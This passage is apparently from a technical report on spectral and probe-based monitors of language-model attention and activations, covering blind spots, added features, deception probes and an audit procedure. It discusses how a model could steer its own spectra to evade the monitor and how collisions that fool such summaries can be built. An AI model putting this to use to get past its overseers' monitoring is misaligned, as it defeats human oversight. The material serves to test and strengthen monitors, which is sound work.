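A model would need to know roughly how the monitor works and which texts produce benign readings to steer its own spectrum deliberately. Most models never receive the monitor's score. An agent that could read the alerts or run a copy of its own weights would have much better information, so a reviewer should find out whether the deployed system allows either. No published evidence shows that a model has deliberately changed its spectrum in this way.

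A model could also have learned during training to produce misleading spectra, without knowing about the monitor. The pressure to do so would have come from the training process, so the relevant evidence is whether the monitor's scores influenced training or the choice between versions of the model.

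## Choosing features that restore what was lost

A designer who finds a damaging collision can add features that depend on more than eigenvalues. Each addition gives up some invariance, and most take more computation. Two earlier examples serve as test cases. The first is the pair of four-token attention matrices $A$ and $B$, which have the same eigenvalues even though their last tokens attend mainly to different names. The second is the feature direction (0.6, 0.8), which means "the user agreed". The opposite direction means "the user refused" but gives the same singular values.

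### Eigenvalues of submatrices

Delete row $j$ and column $j$ from a symmetric $n$-by-$n$ matrix $M$ and call the result $M_j$. Its eigenvalues, together with those of $M$, show how large a part dimension $j$ plays in each eigenvector. If $v_{i,j}$ is entry $j$ of the eigenvector of length 1 for $\lambda_i$, then

$$v_{i,j}^2\prod_{k\neq i}(\lambda_i-\lambda_k)=\prod_{k=1}^{n-1}\big(\lambda_i-\lambda_k(M_j)\big)$$

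In *Eigenvectors from eigenvalues*, Denton, Parke and colleagues (2019) call this the eigenvector-eigenvalue identity. They found versions of it in more than two dozen works, the earliest from 1834, and about half a dozen of these were independent rediscoveries.

The circle of 2-by-2 matrices with eigenvalues 3 and 1, from the section on blind spots, gives a quick check. At angle $t$, deleting the first dimension leaves only the lower diagonal entry, $2-\cos t$. For the eigenvalue 3 the identity gives

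$$v^2\,(3-1)=3-(2-\cos t),\qquad\text{so}\qquad v^2=\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\cos t)$$

At 90 degrees this is 1/2, which matches the eigenvector $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. At 0 degrees it is 1, which matches $(1,0)$.

Adding one number therefore reduces the fibre from a circle to two points, $t$ and $-t$. Their off-diagonal entries have opposite signs, so the monitor's features still don't determine whether the two dimensions tend to agree or disagree in sign. In larger matrices with distinct eigenvalues, the eigenvalues of the matrix and its submatrices likewise determine every squared eigenvector entry, leaving only finitely many choices of sign. Denton and colleagues recover the signs by applying the identity again after mixing pairs of dimensions.

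The identity is an inefficient way to compute eigenvectors, since a single decomposition of $M$ gives them all. It is more useful for working out what submatrix features contain. For activations, we can delete one neuron at a time and recompute the singular values. In the one-feature example, deleting the second neuron leaves a singular value of 1.8, and deleting the first leaves 2.4. For the unrelated direction (0.8, −0.6), these two values are swapped, so a monitor that records which neuron it deleted can tell the two directions apart. However, "The user refused" gives the same values as agreement, 1.8 and 2.4. No function of $X^{\top}X$ can separate agreement from refusal here, because $X$ and $-X$ give the same product.

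For causal attention, the eigenvalues of submatrices add no information about the weights below the diagonal. Deleting a token from a triangular matrix leaves a triangular matrix, whose eigenvalues are the remaining diagonal entries. Denton and colleagues also give a version of the identity for nonsymmetric matrices, but it yields only the product of matching entries in the left and right eigenvectors. If the diagonal entries of a causal attention matrix are distinct, that product is 1 when the eigenvalue is the deleted token's diagonal entry and 0 otherwise, regardless of the weights below the diagonal.

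Symmetrising the attention matrix and keeping its diagonal does help. The largest eigenvalue of $\frac{1}{2}(A+A^{\top})$ is 1.204, against 1.202 for $B$.

### The generalized spectrum

The generalized spectrum adds the eigenvalues of the complement, whose matrix is $J-I-N$ for a graph with adjacency matrix $N$. Here $J=ee^{\top}$ is the matrix of ones and $e$ is the all-ones vector. Writing $\mu=\lambda+1$, a standard determinant formula gives

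$$\det\big(\lambda I-(J-I-N)\big)=\det(\mu I+N)\,\big(1-e^{\top}(\mu I+N)^{-1}e\big)$$

The factor $\det(\mu I+N)$ depends only on the spectrum of $N$. Any new information must come from the other factor, and for large $\mu$ it contains

$$e^{\top}(\mu I+N)^{-1}e=\sum_{k\ge 0}\frac{(-1)^k\,e^{\top}N^ke}{\mu^{k+1}}$$

The number $e^{\top}N^ke$ is the sum of all entries of $N^k$, which is the total number of $k$-step walks. Adding the complement's spectrum therefore gives the total number of walks of each length, while the ordinary spectrum alone gives only the number of closed walks. In the smallest collision, the star has 20 two-step walks and the ring with an isolated node has 16.

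These totals are part of what makes the generalized spectrum strong enough for Xiang's theorem about almost all graphs, but they are worthless for an attention matrix. Each row of $A$ sums to 1, so $Ae=e$. The all-ones vector is already an eigenvector, and $e^{\top}A^ke=T$ for every $k$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. The formula becomes

$$\det\big(\lambda I-(J-I-A)\big)=\det\big((\lambda+1)I+A\big)\left(1-\frac{T}{\lambda+2}\right)$$

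The right-hand side depends only on the spectrum of $A$ and the number of tokens. Both four-token matrices have complement eigenvalues 2, −1.3, −1.4 and −1.5.

Walk totals also carry no information for a standard Laplacian, because its rows all sum to zero. They are informative only when the row sums vary, as in symmetrised attention or a graph that keeps only the strongest links.

### Products of a matrix and its transpose

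The traces of the powers $M$, $M^2$, $M^3$, ... contain exactly the information in the eigenvalues. The traces of products that mix $M$ with its transpose can contain more. Wilhelm Specht proved in 1940 that two real matrices $M$ and $N$ have the same trace for every such product exactly when they differ only by an orthogonal change of coordinates, meaning $N=QMQ^{\top}$ for some orthogonal $Q$. For 2-by-2 matrices, the traces of $M$, $M^2$ and $MM^{\top}$ are enough to decide this.

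The traces of products with up to four factors agree for $A$ and $B$, with a single exception:

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(A^2(A^{\top})^2\big)=2.497,\qquad \mathrm{tr}\big(B^2(B^{\top})^2\big)=2.473$$

This trace is the sum of the squared entries of $A^2$, which measure how strongly tokens attend to each other in two steps. It is sensitive to where attention goes because these two-step weights depend on which earlier token each token attends to.

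By Specht's theorem, even the full set of traces of products of a matrix and its transpose can't detect a rotation. A symmetric matrix equals its transpose, so these traces depend only on its spectrum and still can't distinguish the star from the ring. An activation matrix is usually not square, so the only possible products alternate $X$ and $X^{\top}$, and their traces depend only on singular values. Adding these traces therefore provides no new information for activation monitors or for Noël's symmetric Laplacian.

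Causal attention matrices are much easier to tell apart. If two of them have the same diagonal in the same order, with no repeated entries, and an orthogonal $Q$ turns one into the other, then they are equal. The vector with a 1 for the last token and zeros elsewhere is an eigenvector of both, with the same eigenvalue, so $Q$ can at most flip its sign. Removing the last token and repeating the argument shows that $Q$ only flips signs. Softmax makes all permitted weights positive, so sign flips can't turn one attention matrix into a different one.

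In principle, then, these traces and the ordered diagonal identify the whole attention matrix. But a text of 100 tokens has 4,950 free weights per head, and determining them all takes at least that many numbers. The matrix can change in 4,753 independent directions without changing its diagonal or column sums, and a few traces rule out only a few of them. The traces also take more computation than a causal spectrum, which requires only reading the diagonal. Squaring the matrix for 2,000 tokens takes about 1.3 billion multiplications per head.

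### Ranking graph features with the Weisfeiler–Leman test

Graph theorists commonly measure features like these against the Weisfeiler–Leman tests. The simplest, 1-WL, starts by giving all nodes the same colour. In each round, a node's new colour records its old colour and the number of neighbours it has of each colour. The test distinguishes two graphs if their final colour counts differ. A stronger version, 2-WL, colours pairs of nodes. The new colour of $(x,y)$ records its old colour and, for every node $z$, the colours of $(x,z)$ and $(z,y)$.

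Eigenvalues and 1-WL each detect differences that the other misses. One round of 1-WL separates the star from the ring with an isolated node, because their node degrees differ. But 1-WL can't distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles, since every node in both has two neighbours. Their spectra differ, because 1 is an eigenvalue of the ring and not of the triangles.

2-WL is stronger than the spectrum at distinguishing graphs. *Spectra of symmetric powers of graphs and the Weisfeiler-Lehman refinements* (2008) proves by induction that two node pairs with the same colour after $r$ rounds are joined by the same number of $r$-step walks. So if two graphs have the same colour counts, they have the same number of closed walks of each length, and therefore the same eigenvalues.

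Several options lie between the spectrum and 2-WL. Arvind, Fuhlbrück and colleagues (2023), in *On a Hierarchy of Spectral Invariants for Graphs*, describe them in terms of walks:

| Feature of an undirected graph | Walks it counts |
|---|---|
| Spectrum | Closed walks, added over the whole graph |
| Generalized spectrum | Closed walks and all walks, both as totals |
| Spectrum with squared eigenvector entries | Closed walks from each node |
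| Fürer's weak invariant | Closed walks from each node, with its walks to every other node |

One-node deletions provide the squared eigenvector entries. Fürer's invariant also uses products of eigenvector entries for pairs of nodes. It determines the generalized spectrum, and Arvind and colleagues proved that it identifies almost all graphs, though it is strictly weaker than 2-WL. They also point out that 1-WL alone identifies almost all graphs. The plain spectrum is still only conjectured to do this, so a designer who just wants to tell random graphs apart has little reason to start with eigenvalues.

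*Homomorphism Expressivity of Spectral Invariant Graph Neural Networks* (Gai, Du and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that receive those pairwise products as edge labels and then refine node colours. These networks are strictly stronger than 1-WL and strictly weaker than 2-WL. They can count all rings of up to seven nodes, and one round of refinement is enough for rings of up to six. The spectrum alone isn't enough to count even the four-node rings in the smallest collision.

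This approach has a limit. In *Weisfeiler-Leman and Graph Spectra*, Rattan and Seppelt (2021) studied a test that marks one node, runs 1-WL, and repeats this for every node. They proved that the test detects every difference that the spectra of the usual graph matrices or Fürer's invariant can detect. For a graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges, the test takes time proportional to $n(n+m)\log n$, compared with $n^3\log n$ for 2-WL. This is much faster for sparse graphs, but not for full attention matrices, which have about $n^2$ edges.

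This ranking has limited value for real attention, because Weisfeiler–Leman tests compare colours for exact equality and softmax weights are hardly ever exactly equal. Even 1-WL, adapted to weighted edges, would separate almost any two attention matrices, including two from harmless runs. If each token's starting colour is its self-attention, 1-WL separates $A$ from $B$ in one round, because the token with colour 0.3 gives the token with colour 1 a weight of 0.2 in $A$ and 0.4 in $B$. The ranking is a guide to which collisions must remain, but a designer still has to measure whether a difference stands out from ordinary variation.

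### Signals on the attention graph

All the features ranked above ignore the hidden activations. Noël's smoothness and high-frequency energy ratio use them by treating them as signals on the attention graph. Renumbering the tokens still doesn't change these features if attention and activations are reordered in the same way. Smoothness requires modest extra computation to find the distances between tokens' activations, while the energy ratio also requires eigenvectors.

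The symmetric Laplacians of $A$ and $B$ have the same eigenvalues, so smoothness can differ only through the weighted sum of squared distances between activations. If $x_i$ is the activation of token $i$, the sum for $A$ minus the sum for $B$ is

$$-0.2\,(x_1-x_2)\cdot(x_3-x_4)$$

Suppose tokens 1 and 3 have the activation (1, 0) and tokens 2 and 4 have (0, 1). The smoothness is then 0.70 for $A$ and 0.58 for $B$, a far clearer separation than any eigenvalue gave. But if the two differences in the formula are perpendicular, smoothness does not separate $A$ and $B$.

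A designer can also use the lengths of the head's output vectors as features. If the vectors above are value vectors, the last token's output is (0.3, 0.7) under $A$ and (0.5, 0.5) under $B$, with lengths 0.76 and 0.71. The model already computes these outputs, so recording their lengths takes little extra computation. Using these lengths also addresses the problem of sinks with tiny value vectors.

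These signal features can't distinguish "the user agreed" from "the user refused", no matter how many the designer adds, because rotations and reflections preserve distances and lengths.

### Networks that ignore order but not rotation

A neural network can learn its own features from the whole matrix while ignoring order by design. SRI International built the permutation-invariant network in the TrojAI programme, and Reese and colleagues explain how the team arrived at it. A general function of three inputs has 13 coefficients up to second order. If reordering the inputs must not change the result, only four free coefficients remain:

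$$f(x)=a+b\sum_i x_i+c\sum_i x_i^2+d\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)^2$$

The number stays at four however many inputs there are. For matrices, the SRI team alternated ordinary layers with a fixed set of pooling operations. When rows and columns are reordered together, as in an attention matrix, the operations include taking the diagonal, transposing, averaging, and multiplying entry by entry or as matrices. When rows and columns can be reordered separately, as in an activation matrix, they include averages over rows and columns, entry-by-entry products and the triple product $XX^{\top}X$.

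The triple product gives the network access to singular values, and the entry-by-entry product lets it detect rotations. For example, the fourth powers of the entries in the toy activation matrix add up to 4 before the 45-degree rotation and 5 after it. In the attention case, the network can use transposes and matrix multiplication to build the trace that separates $A$ from $B$, although training may not find that feature.

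Memory use is the main drawback. A sample configuration in the TrojAI report expands each matrix entry into 128 numbers in its first layer. At 32 bits per number, one intermediate result for ten layers of 1,000-by-1,000 weights takes about 5 gigabytes, and training has to store several. The activation matrix of a 200-token text with 4,096 dimensions would need about 0.4 gigabytes. That is feasible for one layer, but demanding if the monitor has to cover many layers at every step of writing.

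The evidence for this design comes from backdoor detection, so it only suggests how well the design might work on activations. On the malware round where the network had beaten histograms of weights and eigenvalues, the same team reached a higher AUROC, 0.91, with histograms of weight gradients on inputs that contained a candidate trigger. Switching to gradients also raised the score on an image round from 0.68 to 0.90, but gradient features reached only 0.51 on an object-detection round. A defender also needs suitable trigger inputs to use these gradients.

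Sorting ignores order with much less computation. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, also tried singular vectors and aligning the neurons of different models, but neither reliably beat sorting all the weights in a block. Sorting keeps every value, so it detects the rotation of the toy matrix. However, it can't distinguish $A$ from $B$ because they contain the same ten nonzero weights in different places.

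A network that ignores neuron order also has its own collisions. It can separate agreement from refusal in the one-feature example, because the entries of the activation matrix add up to 7 in one case and −7 in the other. But if agreement had the direction (0.7, −0.7), its opposite would be (−0.7, 0.7), the same two numbers in reverse order. The network would then give both the same score, even though the next layer could easily distinguish them.

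### Probes that read fixed directions

A linear probe multiplies a token's activations by a fixed list of weights, usually learned from labelled examples, and adds up the results. With the weights (0.6, 0.8), the three tokens in the one-feature example score 1, 2 and 2 for "the user agreed", −1, −2 and −2 for "the user refused", and all zeros for the unrelated direction. The probe therefore recovers the meaning that a list of singular values discards, and it takes only 4,096 multiplications per token in a model of width 4,096.

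Unlike a spectral summary, a probe is not invariant to rotation or neuron order. It works for one layer of one model, and a retrained model may need a new probe. Changes perpendicular to the probe's weights also have no effect on its output, so each token's activations can vary in 4,095 dimensions without being detected.

Deception probes can perform very well on familiar data. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reported AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999 on Llama-3.3-70B. *Position* (2026) then tested those probes on falsehoods without intent to deceive, such as sarcasm, "wrong answers only" games, and a model playing a medieval peasant or reciting a deceptive line. The probes often flagged these as deceptive too.

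*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested this weakness on four sizes of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models. Probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data but did much worse under eight changes of style. According to a summary of the paper, the styles included pirate speech, slang and poetry, and the average AUROC fell to 0.76 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.49, no better than guessing, for the 27-billion-parameter one. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the average on the other four to 0.98 for both models.

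This recovery is the best argument for preferring probes to plain spectra. The activations already contained the information, and the probe learned to use it from more varied training data. More varied data can't help a spectral detector separate activations whose spectra collide, because its inputs are identical.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* also found that a single dimension captured little of the signal, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more dimensions recovered it. A designer should therefore plan for several directions per behaviour. However, according to the same summary, the experiment's data relied on system prompts that told the model to be honest or deceptive, so the probes may partly detect the instruction to lie.

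A change in style is also easier for a probe to handle than a new kind of deception. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), five probes scored 0.57 to 0.72 on deception data unlike their training data. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the honest examples, they caught 2% to 8% of the deceptive ones.

The choice of directions may explain part of this. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* finds that the directions a probe weights most heavily seem to encode surface features of its training source. The researchers had a language model pick the directions that looked like general signs of deception, and trained the probe only on those. This closed 78% of the gap to an ideal selection on an insider-trading test, but only 25% on a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

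### The options applied to the two examples

The smoothness and probe rows below use the same two-dimensional vectors as the section on signals. The probe in the first comparison reads the first dimension of the last token's head output.

| Addition | $A$ | $B$ | Separates $A$ from $B$? | Separates "agreed" from "refused"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues after deleting the last token or one neuron | 1, 0.5, 0.4 | 1, 0.5, 0.4 | No | No |
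| Complement's eigenvalues | 2, −1.3, −1.4, −1.5 | 2, −1.3, −1.4, −1.5 | No | Not applicable |
| Trace of $M^2(M^{\top})^2$ | 2.497 | 2.473 | Yes | Not applicable |
| Smoothness | 0.70 | 0.58 | Yes | No |
| Sorted entries | Same ten weights | Same ten weights | No | Yes |
| Order-invariant network | Depends on training | Depends on training | It can | It can |
| Linear probe | 0.3 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes, with weights (0.6, 0.8) |

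The trace differs by only 1%, which ordinary variation between texts could easily hide. Smoothness and the probe show larger gaps, but the size of these gaps depends on the vectors in the example. In general, moving from $A$ to $B$ changes a probe's reading by $0.2\,p\cdot(V_1-V_2)$, where $p$ is the probe's weight vector and $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the value vectors of the two names. If $p$ is perpendicular to $V_1-V_2$, the probe cannot detect the switch.

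To monitor one fixed model, I would start with probes on several directions and the lengths of the head outputs, and use the spectrum to detect changes in size and spread. A detector that has to work across separately trained models can't rely on fixed directions, so an order-invariant network is a better starting point if there is enough memory.

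## Testing a spectral monitor before relying on it

Made-up matrices can expose a blind spot, but only recorded runs can show how much it matters on real text. The five checks below catch most of the ways a reported AUROC can mislead. It makes sense to run them in order, because the early ones need little more than scores, labels and text lengths, and a monitor that fails them may not be worth testing further.

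### Control for length

Wrong answers are often longer than right ones, and most spectral summaries change with the number of tokens, so a detector can score well just by measuring length. Dahlem and colleagues fed models the right and hallucinated answers that three benchmarks supply. Answer length alone gave an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.74 on MedHallu (a set of medical questions), and 0.56 on TruthfulQA.

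*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple length statistics often match or beat more elaborate detectors. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, a classifier that used only length scored 0.843, and adding the model's confidence and details of the case raised the score only to 0.858.

Dahlem and colleagues describe three ways that sequence length can affect a score, one of which is through hidden activations. LLM-Check centres these activations before computing its hidden score, which adds a term that grows like $\log(n-1)$ for $n$ tokens. EigenTrack's noise law also depends on the number of rows, but a fixed-size sliding window keeps that number constant once it is full.

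Text length also affects attention matrices, because each token's attention weight on itself tends to shrink as the text grows. LapEigvals also keeps the largest $k$ values from a list that gets longer with the text, and the top ten of 2,000 values tend to exceed the top ten of 200. Length affects output probabilities the least. Their average over a text depends little on length, but the highest token uncertainty tends to be greater in a long text than in a short one.

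To remove these effects, Dahlem and colleagues compare only answers of similar length:

1. Sort the answers by length, not counting the prompt, and cut the list into bins of equal size. Use the smallest number of bins that leaves score and length nearly uncorrelated within each bin (a rank correlation below 0.10), with at least 25 pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer per bin.
2. In each bin, fit a straight line that predicts the score from the length, and keep only the difference between the score and the line.
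3. Compute the AUROC in each bin, and average the results with weights proportional to the number of pairs.

If bin $b$ has $h_b$ hallucinated and $c_b$ correct answers, the result is

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{controlled}} = \frac{\sum_b h_b c_b\,\mathrm{AUROC}_b}{\sum_b h_b c_b}$$

Length-matched AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one hallucinated and one correct answer of similar length, that the detector puts in the right order. The minimum of 25 pairs is too low, since five hallucinated and five correct answers are enough to meet it. An AUROC from ten such answers has a standard error of about 0.19 when the detector's score is uninformative.

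The bins are necessary because a straight line often fits badly. In *HalluCXR*, the hallucination rate fell from 59% in the shortest fifth of responses to 35% in the next, then rose to 97% in the longest. Rescaling can also overcorrect. Dahlem and colleagues found that one eigenvalue feature on GPT-2 had a correlation of 0.78 with length, and dividing it by $\sqrt{n}$ changed the correlation to −0.61.

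Controlling for length lowered AUROCs by up to 0.28. The drop was about 0.09 for LLM-Check's hidden features and close to zero for output entropy. Dahlem and colleagues give the remaining AUROCs of their own attention features as 0.62 to 0.84, but only 15 of the 45 values for these features in their main table reach 0.62. The other 30 lie between 0.53 and 0.61.

They also report the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC. With 300 answers of each kind, a purely random score would average about 0.52 under this rule, so values near 0.53 are very weak evidence of a real signal.

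Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Golinski and colleagues, 2025) shows that if both the detector's score and the labelling method depend on length, the AUROC shifts in a consistent direction and can favour the wrong detector. Other shared influences have the same effect, and these might include vocabulary or writing style when a language model does the labelling. Length bins don't remove these other influences, so a team should also check a sample of the labels by hand.

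*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) is a good example of how to present the results, because it gives the AUROC, the error margin and the share of hallucinations for each length group. A single average would have hidden how little evidence there was about long answers. The detector scored between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four quarters of the data, but in the longest tenth, which had only 31 answers, it scored 0.865 with a margin of 0.080.

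### Compare with simpler features

A spectral monitor should outperform features that can be explained without spectral theory. For attention, these include the average attention each token receives (its sink score) and the mean log self-attention of each head. The eigenvalues of a causal attention matrix are its diagonal entries, so those entries are not a separate baseline for the eigenvalues. Every baseline should use the same labels, classifier and tuning as the monitor.

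The comparison between LapEigvals and SinkProbe, which uses only sink scores, is the best published example. Binkowski and colleagues tested both on four models and seven datasets, including two of math word problems (GSM8K and UMWP). Each cell gives the AUROC for LapEigvals, then for SinkProbe.

| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.825 / 0.845 | 0.775 / 0.854 | 0.826 / 0.824 | 0.804 / 0.811 |
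| HaluEval | 0.837 / 0.847 | 0.822 / 0.846 | 0.878 / 0.890 | 0.831 / 0.849 |
| NQ-Open | 0.736 / 0.758 | 0.820 / 0.821 | 0.787 / 0.789 | 0.765 / 0.787 |
| SQuADv2 | 0.753 / 0.769 | 0.767 / 0.764 | 0.785 / 0.798 | 0.777 / 0.790 |
| TriviaQA | 0.824 / 0.835 | 0.859 / 0.877 | 0.874 / 0.88 | 0.860 / 0.878 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.748 / 0.785 | 0.755 / 0.761 | 0.757 / 0.778 | 0.806 / 0.821 |
| UMWP | 0.720 / 0.757 | 0.862 / 0.896 | 0.834 / 0.879 | 0.847 / 0.876 |

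The individual gaps are often small, but SinkProbe is ahead in 26 of the 28 cells, by an average of 0.02. These are raw AUROCs, so length may explain part of both results.

Even the mean log self-attention, which is one number per head, beats LapEigvals in 6 of the 28 cells and ties in another. On UMWP with Llama-3.2-3B it scores 0.809, well above both methods in the table. A good baseline can also use very few features. When Binkowski and colleagues trained SinkProbe's classifier with a penalty that pushes weights to zero, it used only 1% to 4% of the sink scores, including 38 of 6,720 for GSM8K on Llama-3.2-3B.

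If a simple feature does as well as the spectrum, the team should normally use it, because people can look up which tokens received the attention and know what a change in the feature's value means.

### Scramble part of the matrix

A random control keeps one property of a recorded matrix and scrambles the rest. The team makes many scrambled copies, computes the feature $x$ on each, and expresses the original value as a distance from the copies:

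$$z = \frac{x - \text{mean of the copies}}{\text{standard deviation of the copies}}$$

If $z$ no longer separates good runs from bad ones, the property that the copies share probably carried the signal.

Dahlem and colleagues applied this to two features. Conductance measures the worst bottleneck in a graph. To compute it, split the nodes into two groups and divide the weight of the edges between them by the total edge weight attached to the lighter group. The conductance $\phi$ is the smallest such ratio over all splits, which Dahlem and colleagues approximate because an exact search is too slow. The other feature is $\sigma_2$, the second-largest singular value of the normalised attention matrix. A classical result, the Cheeger inequality, connects them:

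$$\frac{\phi^2}{2} \le 1-\sigma_2 \le 2\phi$$

On Pythia-160M, conductance and $\sigma_2$ had a correlation of −0.99 across texts, and both had raw AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98 on HaluEval. When the scrambled copies preserved the total attention each token receives (the column sums), the AUROC for conductance fell to between 0.51 and 0.57 across the configurations tested, while the AUROC for $\sigma_2$ fell only to between 0.72 and 0.80. Conductance was therefore mostly an indirect measure of column sums, while $\sigma_2$ also captured other information.

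When copies matched only the entropy of the attention, however, conductance kept its signal on all five architectures, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.97. Each control tests only one explanation, so passing one control doesn't rule out the other explanations.

Text length can also affect the $z$ values. A longer text gives a larger matrix, whose copies usually vary less, so the same deviation produces a larger $z$. A team should therefore control for length in the $z$ values as well.

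Exchanging attention between two rows, as in the four-token matrices $A$ and $B$, leaves the LapEigvals features exactly the same. A team can use this exchange as a control, since the standard deviation of the copies is zero. If the team's code gives any other result, it isn't computing the published formula.

### Change the data and the kind of failure

A detector may have learned the habits of one dataset. The simplest test is to train it on one dataset and evaluate it on another. Binkowski and colleagues did this for LapEigvals on Llama-3.1-8B:

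| Trained on | CoQA | HaluEval | NQOpen | SQuADv2 | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.830 | 0.790 | 0.748 | 0.743 | 0.786 | 0.629 |
| HaluEval | 0.685 | 0.873 | 0.796 | 0.778 | 0.848 | 0.595 |
| NQOpen | 0.656 | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.748 | 0.843 | 0.564 |
| SQuADv2 | 0.673 | 0.801 | 0.806 | 0.791 | 0.841 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA | 0.702 | 0.813 | 0.818 | 0.773 | 0.889 | 0.522 |
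| TruthfulQA | 0.590 | 0.552 | 0.529 | 0.569 | 0.631 | 0.829 |

Among the five larger datasets, a detector's average score falls from 0.84 on the dataset it was trained on to 0.77 on the others. The loss is fairly modest, but the test is easy because all five datasets contain English questions with short answers and the same model labelled them. Transfer to TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, is much worse. The detector trained on TriviaQA scores 0.522 there, barely better than guessing, while plain eigenvalues of the attention matrix score 0.616.

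Rewording the prompt matters far less. Four different prompts gave AUROCs between 0.882 and 0.895 on TriviaQA.

The same features can also work less well in a different kind of detector. *MMD-Flagger* (Mitsuzawa and Garreau, 2025) used LapEigvals features without training on labels, by measuring how they change when the model generates answers with more or less randomness. On a multilingual benchmark, the AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.74, depending on the model and settings. This does not test the original classifier, but it suggests that the classifier's performance depends heavily on labelled examples from the right setting.

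If a signal's sign reverses, the monitor flags the good runs, which is worse than a loss of accuracy. Dahlem and colleagues found that hallucinated answers tended to have low conductance on HaluEval, where 47.5% fell in the lowest third of conductance values, and high conductance on MedHallu, where 45.1% fell in the highest third. They interpret this as two kinds of failure, one in which attention is too concentrated and one in which it is too diffuse.

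Answer length could be a simpler explanation for the reversal. Hallucinated answers are longer than correct ones on HaluEval and somewhat shorter on MedHallu, so a feature that falls with length would show the same reversal. The direction of the effect was consistent across length bins in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

Dahlem and colleagues recommend using 50 to 100 labelled examples for each model and dataset to set the direction. This is enough for a fairly strong signal but not for a weak one. If the true AUROC is 0.62, a balanced sample of 50 examples gives the wrong direction about 7% of the time. If it is 0.55, the risk is about 27% with 50 examples and 19% with 100.

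### Look for collisions in recorded runs

The previous checks measure average performance, whereas a search for collisions looks for individual failures that the monitor can't distinguish from good runs. For each recorded failure, the team finds the benign run of similar length with the closest summary. It then compares the distance between the two summaries with a threshold, such as the typical distance between runs of the same question with slightly different wording. Failures that fall within the threshold are worth reviewing by hand, especially if many are of the same kind.

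The team can also construct collisions instead of waiting for them to occur. Research on model metamers offers a precedent. A metamer is an input optimised to produce the same internal response in a network as a different reference input. In 2023, Feather and colleagues made metamers for vision and hearing models, and people could barely recognise the ones that matched the reference in the deeper layers.

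Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, applied the idea to networks that classify the nodes of a graph. Starting from random node features, they adjusted the input step by step to reduce

$$\frac{\lVert h' - h\rVert^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is the reference graph's activation at a chosen layer and $h'$ is the new graph's. They found such metamers in all six architectures they tried. For one standard network on Cora, a network of scientific papers, the new features had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 to the originals, yet 96% of the nodes kept their predicted class.

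They explain this by counting dimensions. If a layer's input has $d$ numbers and its output responds to small changes in only $r$ independent directions, then small changes in the other $d - r$ directions leave the output nearly unchanged. Wider hidden layers and training on adversarial examples both reduced the effect.

Changing the edges gave a different result. For the two architectures tested, the search ended with graphs almost identical in structure to the originals, yet only about 80% of the nodes kept their class. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that structural metamers don't exist for these networks. It could also mean that the search was too weak, since an edge is either present or absent and gradient methods handle binary choices poorly.

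Someone testing a spectral monitor needs to hold the summary fixed and look for changes in what the model does. For many spectral summaries this takes no optimisation, because a random rotation of the activations or an exchange of attention between rows changes the matrix but not the summary. The tester can put the altered matrix into an offline copy of the model and check whether the next word changes.

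This test sets internal values directly, so it shows only which collisions would matter if the model could reach them. If a search finds nothing, a different search might still succeed.

### A worked audit

All numbers in this example are invented. A company has a model that answers questions about its documents, and it wants to use a LapEigvals monitor to flag wrong answers. Its test set has 2,000 answers, 500 of them wrong. The monitor's raw AUROC is 0.80, and length alone gives 0.73. The team divides the answers into four length bins:

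| Answer length | Wrong | Right | Pairs | AUROC within the bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 50 | 450 | 22,500 | 0.66 |
| Second quarter | 75 | 425 | 31,875 | 0.70 |
| Third quarter | 125 | 375 | 46,875 | 0.73 |
| Longest quarter | 250 | 250 | 62,500 | 0.75 |

Weighted by pairs, the controlled AUROC is 0.72. The monitor therefore detects something besides length, but less than its raw score suggested.

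A classifier trained on column averages reaches 0.71 with the same control, and the 95% interval for the difference is −0.01 to 0.03. The team then scrambles where each token sends its attention but leaves self-attention unchanged. A monitor trained on the scrambled copies scores 0.61, so most of the signal lies in which tokens receive attention.

The original monitor scores 0.66 on summaries, a task it was not trained for, and 0.54 on answers that quote the right document but name the wrong person. In the collision search, 140 of the 500 wrong answers have a benign neighbour within the yardstick distance, and 90 of those 140 contain a wrong name or date, which explains the 0.54 score.

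The team also has to allow for how rare errors are in real use. Suppose the company's model gives 10,000 answers a day and 4% are wrong. At a threshold that flags 5% of right answers, the monitor catches 32% of wrong ones. It therefore raises 128 correct alarms and 480 false ones a day, so about one alarm in five is correct. Flagging the longest answers instead, with the same number of false alarms, would catch 88 errors, so the monitor's benefit is catching 40 more errors a day.

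The team replaces the eigenvalues with column averages, which do about as well and are easier to inspect. It uses the score to choose which answers people review first, and adds a separate check of names and dates against the source document. It does not treat a low score as evidence that an answer is correct, and it will repeat the audit whenever the model or prompt format changes.

### Why accuracy on natural errors doesn't measure resistance to evasion

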